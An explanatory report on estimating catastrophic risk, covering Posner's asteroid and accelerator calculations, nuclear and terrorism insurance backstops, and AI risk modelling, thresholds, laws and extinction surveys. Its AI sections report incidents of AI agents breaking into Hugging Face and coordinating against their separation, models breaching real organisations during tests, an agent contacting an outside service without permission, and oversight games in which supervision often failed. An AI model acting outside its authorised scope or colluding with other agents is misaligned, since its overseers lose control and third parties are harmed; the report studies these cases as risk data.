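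Posner, oddly, valued the loss from everyone's death at a fifth of the loss from 1.5 billion deaths. He used $2 million per life for the smaller asteroid but only $50,000 for the larger one, arguing that people tend to ignore risks below 1 in a million. Parson finds none of his reasons for the reduction persuasive. At $2 million per life, the larger asteroid would justify much more spending. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling, in a review excerpted by the Center for Effective Government, called Posner's attempts to patch the holes in cost-benefit analysis "futile".

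### What the method leaves out

Parson's more basic objection is that Posner compares total spending with total loss, although the right budget depends on what the next dollar achieves. Suppose spending E lowers the yearly probability P in proportion to 1/Eᵃ, so that 1% more spending cuts the probability by about a%. The government wants to minimise E + P × L, where L is the loss. At the minimum,

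E/L = a × P

Posner's ratio therefore equals the true probability only if a is 1. If a is 0.1, the best budget is a tenth of the expected loss, and if no measure works, the best budget is zero. Parson tolerates the shortcut when comparing numbers that are very far apart, such as 1 in 750 million and 1 in 250,000.

Deciding which spending to count is also hard. *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, an article in Reason magazine, objects that intelligence, military action and medical research also protect Americans against an engineered plague. It guesses that all this effort implies a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. By Posner's formula, a probability of 1 in 1,000 would require spending $1 trillion a year, which is too much, but 1 in 10,000 would require $100 billion, which is easier to defend.

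### A particle accelerator and the end of the Earth

The method worked much worse for the accelerator that Brookhaven National Laboratory started in 2000. A few physicists had asked whether its collisions could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert nearby matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Most experts thought this practically impossible. Physicists set an upper limit on the probability by using the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years.

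Posner said that nobody was spending anything to reduce this risk, which implies a probability of zero. Parson allows $1 million a year for safety reviews and delay, which implies a probability of 1 in 600 million. Neither figure helps much, because the only obvious precaution was to close the machine, which would have meant giving up its scientific benefit.

Posner therefore turned to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He valued the research at $250 million a year, which exceeded the cost of the machine by $400 million in present value over ten years. Against this he set a $600 trillion loss with a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million. The result depends almost entirely on that probability:

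| Yearly probability | Where it comes from | Present value of the risk | Net benefit of the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | Brookhaven's main upper limit | $10 billion | −$9.8 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | Posner's choice | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 1 in 500 million | Upper limit from CERN, the European laboratory | $10 million | $400 million |
| 1 in 500 billion | Brookhaven's lowest upper limit | $10,000 | $400 million |

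Multiplying an upper limit on the probability by the loss gives the maximum expected loss, not a best estimate of it. Physicists at Harvard rejected Posner's calculation, and one of them, Gary Feldman, told The Harvard Crimson that risk-benefit analysis is useful only "if the risk is non-zero". Changing the value assigned to the research can also reverse the answer. If the research were worth less than about $200 million a year, the accelerator would not have been worth building even if it were perfectly safe.

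Parson concludes that numbers this flexible cannot settle the question, which is really how much risk a society should accept in the pursuit of knowledge. The machine ran for about 25 years without destroying the Earth, but this is little evidence that it was safe, since nobody would have survived to record a catastrophe.

### Three layers of cover for a reactor accident

When Congress wanted private companies to build reactors in the 1950s, it could not wait for a reliable accident probability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the companies' liability and arranged money for victims in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current layers of cover for a large reactor:

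| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Premiums charged after an accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | About $0.75 billion |
| Losses above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

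The owners pay the second layer only if an accident causes more than $500 million in damage, and they pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. At that rate, collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If damage exceeds the cap, Congress must consider further compensation, but the act does not specify a source for the money.

The first layer has a market price. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025. That is 0.22% of the $500 million in cover, so insurers must expect to pay out the full amount less than once in 450 years at each site. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

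The second layer spreads the loss across the industry, but it does little to reward a careful owner, because the charge per reactor is the same whether the accident happens at the owner's plant or a competitor's. An owner's main financial reason to prevent an accident at its own plant is to avoid losing the plant.

Claims have never gone beyond the first layer. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, half of the $140 million then available. The Fukushima accident caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own second layer. Congress would have to decide what to do about damage above that limit.

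### What the cap is worth

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because without it owners would have to buy more insurance. In *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, part of a 2008 report on nuclear power, the Congressional Budget Office valued the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor a year, when the cap was about $10 billion. That was less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, cites a higher estimate of $2.3 million and argues that this too is small compared with a reactor's revenue.

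The budget office's explanation accounts for only a small part of its $600,000 annual estimate. The accident it describes would cause $500 billion of damage and happen 3 times in 100 million years, which averages $15,000 a year. The other $585,000 must come from accidents the office did not describe, or from a mistake. The office did warn readers not to treat the estimate as precise.

Any such estimate depends on accident frequencies, which are very uncertain, as discussed earlier. An accident as costly as Fukushima would exceed today's $16.3 billion cap by about $74 billion. If the yearly chance per reactor is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss above the cap is $740,000 per reactor per year. At 1 in 10,000, it is $7.4 million. The budget office calculated that an extra $6 million a year would raise the cost of power by 1%, so the subsidy looks modest even at the higher frequency.

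But insurers would charge more than the expected loss. To guarantee another $74 billion, they would have to keep roughly that much money available every year. If that cost them 5% a year, the total would be $3.7 billion, or $39 million for each of 95 reactors, even if the chance of an accident were tiny. The government can offer the same protection without setting money aside, because it can tax or borrow after an accident. The budget office's method leaves out the value of this help.

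### The federal backstop for terrorism

Before the attacks of September 2001, insurers commonly included terrorism in commercial property policies without a separate charge. They then began to exclude it, which delayed construction because lenders would not finance buildings without the cover, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers. In return, the government shares the largest losses.

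Federal payments can begin once an attack has cost the industry $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it collected the year before on the relevant types of policy. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $1 billion of losses would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the other $800 million, or $360 million in total. The government would pay $640 million and could later recover some or all of it through a surcharge on policyholders. Neither insurers nor the government must pay for losses above $100 billion a year.

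| | Reactor accidents | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| What insurers price | The first $500 million at each site | Their deductible and 20% of further losses |
| What they refused | Larger liabilities, and any nuclear damage under ordinary policies | Cover without federal support, in many cases after 2001 |
| What the state absorbs | Possibly losses above $16.3 billion, if Congress agrees | 80% of losses above the deductibles, at least at first |
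| What nobody has promised to pay | Losses above $16.3 billion, if Congress does not agree | Insured losses above $100 billion |

The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection, so no premium reveals its estimate of the risk. *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (2026), from Congressman Mike Flood's office, notes that the programme has never had to pay a claim. By the 3/n rule, 23 years without a claim show only that the annual chance of one is below about 13%. The record also depends on the Treasury's decisions, because it must certify an attack as terrorism before the programme can pay, and it did not certify the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013.

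The programme is due to expire on 31 December 2027. On 29 June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 for a bill that would extend it through 2034 and, from 2029, raise the minimum loss for a certified attack from $5 million to $10 million (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). Senators from both parties have offered their version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the American Public Power Association. Cameron Hermann, an actuary, questions whether a programme designed for physical attacks could cope with a catastrophic cyberattack, which may be harder to certify.

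## Advanced AI: risk models and risk thresholds

AI developers regularly have to decide whether to release a model more capable than any before it. Criminals or terrorists might use the model to attack computer networks or build weapons, or the model might act against its developer's wishes. Neither kind of catastrophe has a loss record. AI also combines two difficulties from earlier sections, because the technology can fail in ways nobody has listed, as a reactor can, and attackers adapt to whatever defences they meet, as terrorists do.

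Most developers have avoided estimating risk and rely on capability thresholds, which are limits on what an AI system can do before it needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold instead limits the probability of a given harm. It is useful only if somebody can estimate that probability, so several groups have tried to adapt the methods engineers use to estimate the risk of reactor accidents.

### Adapting the reactor method

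A reactor's fault trees use the failure rates of pumps and valves. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why this method doesn't work for a modern AI system. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, its behaviour changes when developers retrain it, and a capable system may find ways to fail that its designers never considered. They compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

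Their version starts from what the system can do rather than from its parts. Assessors work through a list of its capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances (the tools and access it has), and ask what hazards could follow from each. They then trace the paths from the system to harm in society, including ways one failure could spread through connected systems.

Next, the assessors estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and record their evidence and assumptions. They choose from broad bands because Wisakanto and colleagues think exact probabilities would be unjustified with so little data. A workbook then combines the results into a report card for the whole system. The framework's formula multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it does, and the probability that the misuse causes harm (quoted in Murray, Barrett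 and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*).

Bands show uncertainty better than a precise guess, but multiplying them quickly widens the range. Suppose assessors put the three probabilities at 10% to 100%, 1% to 10%, and 0.1% to 1%. The result could be anything from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, so a regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 could not tell whether the system was below it. Murray and colleagues also warn that the framework may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

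### Multiplying attackers by attempts

Murray and his co-authors work at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, and their own method covers fewer scenarios in more detail. Combining the types of attacker, target and attack in their cybersecurity examples would give 560 possibilities, so they select a small representative set. For each scenario, they break the expected yearly loss into four factors:

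expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate by half each, the loss more than triples, to $67.5 million.

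SaferAI's researchers first estimate the four factors for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI, using police reports, security companies' data and past cases. Nobody can directly observe how much a given AI model would change each factor, so the researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as a substitute. Experts estimate each factor assuming that attackers have a model that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty. When a new model comes out, the researchers can use its benchmark score to make a new risk estimate without another round of interviews.

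The experts follow a Delphi process, in which they make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their estimates. The researchers put the answers into a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities in which each one can depend on others. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the loss. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible losses.

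That spread shows only how unsure the experts are about the average loss, though it can look like an exceedance curve. If everyone agreed that a $1 trillion attack would happen once in 1,000 years, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year with no spread, and a reader could miss the trillion-dollar attack. The researchers acknowledge that they probably underestimate fat-tailed risks and recommend modelling the extreme cases separately.

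### A baseline for cybercrime

SaferAI has tried the method on nine kinds of cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives one baseline in full, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock a company's files, steal copies and demand payment.

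The researchers began with roughly 700 groups that carry out such attacks with rented software. They estimated the shares with the right size, targets and methods, then multiplied 700 by those shares to get about 10 groups. Lower estimates at each step gave 1 group, and higher ones gave 40. Their best guess for attempts per group was 200 a year, with a range of 75 to 500.

The best guesses imply 2,000 attempts a year, but the low ends together imply 75 and the high ends imply 20,000. The baseline is very uncertain even before considering AI, although cybercrime happens every day. Criminals don't publish their failures, victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations, and ransom payments vary greatly from year to year. There would be even less evidence for a scenario that has never happened.

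### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so it required as many as 50 estimates from each person. For each estimate, the experts had to give a best guess, a low and a high value, a level of confidence and a reason. To save time, the researchers skipped factors that were already above 85% without AI.

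Because this work can take each expert weeks or months, the team did it for only one of the nine scenarios. For the others, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, and prompted it to answer as five different specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, allows a comparison:

| | Simulated experts compared with human experts |
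|---|---|
| Chances of success at each step | Within 6% on average, and never more than 15% apart |
| Attackers, attempts and damage | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Total risk | Lower, in some cases by more than a factor of ten |
| Disagreement within the group | Smaller |
| Effect of more capable AI | Risk sometimes falls, whereas human estimates of total risk always rise |

Smaller differences in the factors multiply, which helps explain the large difference in the total. If the simulated experts' estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each 70% lower than the human experts' estimates, the product is only 2.7% of the human figure, or about 37 times lower. Close agreement on the chances of success does little to narrow that gap.

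The comparison cannot show which group is right. The human experts also made some odd choices. One estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer at every capability level. The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly did this at all.

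One test of the human review was more encouraging. Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But they tested only one reviewer, and it is easier to notice a false probability than to estimate one correctly.

### What the cyber study found

The estimates covered two levels of AI capability. The lower level was the best available in October 2025, when leading systems solved 55% of the tasks on one benchmark and 12.5% on the other. The higher level was a hypothetical system that could solve every task on both. At the lower level, AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and the estimates rose again at the higher level. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios.

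In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The researchers also traced the reduction to their formula for the mean of quantities such as the number of attackers, (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value and a and b are the lowest and highest.

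Suppose the baseline runs from 1 to 40 groups, with 10 most likely and a mean of 13.5. A simulated expert then says that AI raises the most likely number to 11, but gives a narrow range of 8 to 14. The mean falls to 11, even though the expert thinks AI helps attackers. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages in this way.

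The researchers also assumed that attackers could use AI without safeguards and that defenders would not improve, which makes the estimates too high if either assumption is wrong. They left out entirely new kinds of attack, which makes the estimates too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but they think the comparisons can help defenders set priorities. They also argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, as happened with the *Reactor Safety Study*.

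### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Even a rough risk model might help a developer decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends this approach for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A company or regulator would first choose an acceptable level of risk. Analysts would then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down.

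Suppose a regulator decides that a new model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack. Analysts believe that 10 groups will attempt such an attack each year, and they estimate how much the model would help each group at three levels of test performance. The last column shows the results if the actual number of groups is 100.

| Test result | Added chance of success per group | Attempts that safeguards must stop, 10 groups | Attempts that safeguards must stop, 100 groups |
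|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000,000 | None | None |
| Medium | 1 in 50,000 | 50% | 95% |
| High | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 99.9% |

The capability threshold lies between the low and medium results in both cases, so a tenfold error in the number of groups doesn't change the threshold. The error matters much more for the safeguards. A company that stops 50% of attempts at the medium level would think it had met the limit, but if there were actually 100 groups, the risk would be ten times the limit.

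Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from risk. Developers can measure different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, so that they don't spend heavily on one and neglect another of equal size. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for developers to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. And a limit on risk leaves them free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

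They are much more cautious about using a risk estimate to decide whether a company may release a model. Estimates are still too unreliable, and a strict rule would reward companies for producing low ones. External assessors could reduce that temptation, as could asking different people to estimate each step towards a harm, so that no one person controls the total. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or run more tests.

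Capability thresholds still require a risk estimate, since somebody has to judge how much harm a capability would cause. But analysts can make that judgement before a particular product is waiting for release, and test results are easier to check than a probability of catastrophe. The NRC has used its safety goals in a similar way.

### One failure in a billion flight-hours

Other industries do have numerical limits. Under American aviation rules, any failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. According to Murray and colleagues, that is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

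The figure came from an accident record. European guidance on the same standard explains that serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight-hours, and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore aimed for no more than one serious accident from all system failures in 10 million flight-hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so the limit for each was one in a billion per flight-hour. AI regulators have no comparable accident rate from which to derive a limit.

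British nuclear regulators use two limits for risk to the public. Koessler and colleagues report that a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This allows for some uncertainty, because an estimate in the middle range leads to more safety work instead of a simple yes or no.

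Copying a risk limit from another industry would be hard to justify because the limits vary so much. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly frequency ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. Part of the difference comes from how much activity each limit covers. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million. An AI company with separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would similarly need to know the total risk they allow.

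AI regulators would also have to choose a baseline. Koessler and colleagues suggest measuring how much risk a new model adds, but it is unclear whether to compare the model with a world without AI or with the models competitors already sell. If every company compares its model with its competitors', each can call its contribution small while the total risk keeps growing.

### What developers say they will tolerate

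In 2024, the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues found that the companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in 2025, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not specify what yearly chance of such harm is acceptable.

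The policy xAI published in 2025 comes closer to a numerical limit. It says the company's models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted queries. This limit applies to a model's behavior in a test. The chance of an attack also depends on how many people make such requests, how often they try again, and what they can do with an answer.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. The company planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The Critical rating describes what the model can do, so it does not quantify the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

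Developers can also revise their own limits. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The acceptable risk therefore depends partly on what other companies do, which is the baseline problem again.

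Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants companies to go further and calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced system. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Compton later recalled that the project would have stopped if the chance of the first bomb igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million.

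*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and three co-authors, takes a step towards such a calculation by studying games in which weaker AI systems supervise a stronger one. When the stronger system had an advantage that would win a chess player about 91% of the points, supervision succeeded between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game. These results show that supervision can fail often, but failure in a game is very different from a real loss of control. Nobody has equations for the behaviour of an AI system like those Compton's colleagues used to calculate how fast a fusion reaction would lose heat.

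Asking companies for a risk estimate could still be useful. A company that claims a risk of 1 in a million would have to explain how it reached that figure, and outsiders could challenge the weakest step. But a poorly supported figure could look like a guarantee, as the charts at the front of the *Reactor Safety Study* did.

### Unlisted failures and changing systems

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A complete list would be hard to make because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect and what other software they build around it.

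Wisakanto's team responds with a structured search and a safety margin for whatever the search misses. SaferAI's network could include a "leak" term, the probability of harm through any path missing from the diagram, but the researchers set it to zero for simplicity.

The paths a risk model omits could matter more than all the paths it lists. Suppose analysts using a risk model estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that they missed a path with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. Accounting for that possibility adds 1 in 100,000 to the estimate, ten times the original figure. Analysts have to guess the size of this correction because they cannot measure it.

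A different problem is that attackers adapt. If AI makes an attack more profitable, more criminals will try it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. They justify holding protection constant by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This may be true in the first months after a release, but is less convincing over several years.

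AI systems also change faster than experts can assess them. SaferAI's use of benchmark scores is a sensible response, because assessing a new model then requires only a new score. But once a model solves every task in the benchmark, the score cannot distinguish it from a much more capable one, and the researchers need new tasks and new expert estimates. Models released in 2026 are considerably more capable than those of October 2025, so the study's "current" results are already out of date.

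Estimates are hardest to check for the worst outcomes. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from ordinary cybercrime tenfold and no such increase appears in yearly figures, its developers will know that something is wrong. They would learn very little from many years without a disaster that was expected once in 10,000 years. Reactor analysts had the same difficulty checking their estimates for meltdowns.

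Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, looked at how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations deal with such gaps. All five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply regardless of the estimates. AI developers have trouble meeting the strictest requirements because they cannot inspect a neural network and prove that it will never behave in a particular way. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, several independent layers of protection are probably a better safeguard than a single layer with a very low estimated probability of failure.

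### The incidents of 2026 as precursor data

The NRC learns from partial failures through its precursor programme, and several events in 2026 look like candidates for an AI version of it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

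The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent contacted an outside service without permission. In all these cases, a system acted outside its authorised scope and passed at least one barrier meant to contain it.

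These events are evidence against very low estimates of how often such breaches happen. It is harder to use them to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because the precursor method needs a model of the remaining safeguards. Nobody has a tested model of what would have had to happen next for an AI breach to kill people or cause billions of dollars in damage.

It is also unclear what to count. The 700 agents at Hugging Face exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, so their failures were not independent. An analyst could reasonably count them as one incident, just as one could count Fukushima as one accident or three. The event is better evidence about common-cause failure than about frequency. A company that estimates the risk from one agent and assumes that the others will behave independently could be badly wrong.

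An incident rate also needs a denominator. The NRC knows how many years each reactor has run, but AI companies do not routinely publish how many hours their agents work or how much access they have. Companies may also fail to notice some incidents or choose not to report them. Reports could rise because systems have become more dangerous, because companies use them more, or because monitoring has improved.

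Controlled tests avoid part of this problem because the testers know how many runs they carried out and can calculate a failure rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a full simulation, the model completed an attack on targets outside its authorised scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

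An analyst could use such a rate for one branch of an event tree. If another safeguard stopped 99% of the attacks, about 0.3% of runs would still get through. The estimate would apply only to similar tasks, and it would be too low if the same weakness affected both safeguards. AI precursors can already help measure particular safeguards and reveal shared weaknesses, but they cannot yet provide a yearly probability of catastrophe.

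### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York all ask developers of the most capable AI models to consider catastrophic harm, but none of their rules sets an acceptable probability for it.

| | Harm covered | How the acceptable level is set | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale "systemic" risks, including four named ones | Each company defines its own criteria | None |
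| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Each large developer describes its own thresholds | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, after amendment | Each large developer describes its own approach | None |

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the act. As Touzet and colleagues note, the code explicitly calls on them to model systemic risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

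Signatories also estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, but they may use words instead of numbers. They then use tiers they defined in advance to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The code requires companies to define these tiers by what a model can do, and allows them to add risk estimates. Companies can therefore follow the approach that Koessler and colleagues recommend, but they can also comply without stating a probability.

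California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute to harm on the scale in the table. The harm must come from expert-level help with certain weapons, from serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess such risks and which thresholds they use.

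The law does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material. Two developers could each publish a framework and follow it, even if one set the threshold for 50 deaths at a 1 in 1,000 chance and the other at 1 in a million.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These reports could eventually provide data on precursors to catastrophe, but most of the definition covers events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a breach that hurts nobody may go unreported. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

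New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature first passed covered harm to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

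## Advanced AI: how much to spend and who bears the loss

Developers can comply with the new AI laws without stating how probable a catastrophe is, but a government needs a probability to weigh the cost of preventing one against the expected loss. For the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, the available estimates come mostly from asking people what they think.

### Asking people how likely extinction is

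In the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents saw a version limited to the next 100 years, and others saw one about humans losing control of AI.

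In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, to debate the risks. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups.

| Who answered | Outcome caused by AI | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
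| AI researchers | The same, through loss of control | 10% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts | Death of a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Death of a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |

Individual answers varied widely. In Grace's survey, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The mean answers were about two to three times the medians, so using the mean instead of the median can double or triple the expected loss.

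These percentages express degrees of belief. An insurer can calculate a 0.2% risk of house fire by counting houses, but there are no past cases of advanced AI from which to count how often it killed everyone. Shulman and Thornley accept in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that no long-run frequency exists, and they start from published estimates. They also warn that small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey. Grace's respondents showed the same problem when they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116.

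Track records do not settle which group to believe. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but that does not prove they underestimated the danger.

The time period also matters. If the risk is spread evenly, 5% over a century is about 0.5% per decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade. The risk in the next decade could be much higher if transformative AI arrives soon. People could also survive disempowerment, so an analyst who treats the whole 5% as a risk of death counts some outcomes in which nobody dies.

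### From a 1% risk to $100,000 a person

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates the value of avoiding a 1% risk of extinction. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output. This is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk, so the right budget also depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

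Jones compares this with COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, mainly by avoiding activities that could spread the disease. He concedes that nothing shows 4% was the right amount. A bigger problem with applying the comparison to AI is that nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk, whereas staying at home clearly reduced infections.

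In his model, people choose what share of income, s, to spend on safety each year for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or does not. Without any spending, the risk is 1%. Half of it is beyond anyone's power to remove, and each full year's worth of national output spent on safety halves what remains of the other half. The remaining risk is therefore

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

The model balances the consumption people give up against the value of their remaining lives, which is about 120 years of consumption after discounting and ten years of ageing. In the model, the best share to spend is 15.8% a year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

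| Assumption changed | Best share of output a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| Value of a life cut to $5 million | 8.3% |
| Catastrophe 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best share of output to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, and in 33% it was zero, usually because the risk was small or hard to reduce.

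### A check on the 15.8%

A simple check seems to contradict the main result. Spending 15.8% of income a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income. Cutting the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth only 0.4 years if each life is valued at 120 years of consumption, so the cost is about four times the benefit.

The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The equations measure the value of life in years of consumption but count the sacrifice made over the whole ten-year period as if it lasted one year. Counting all ten years has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten:

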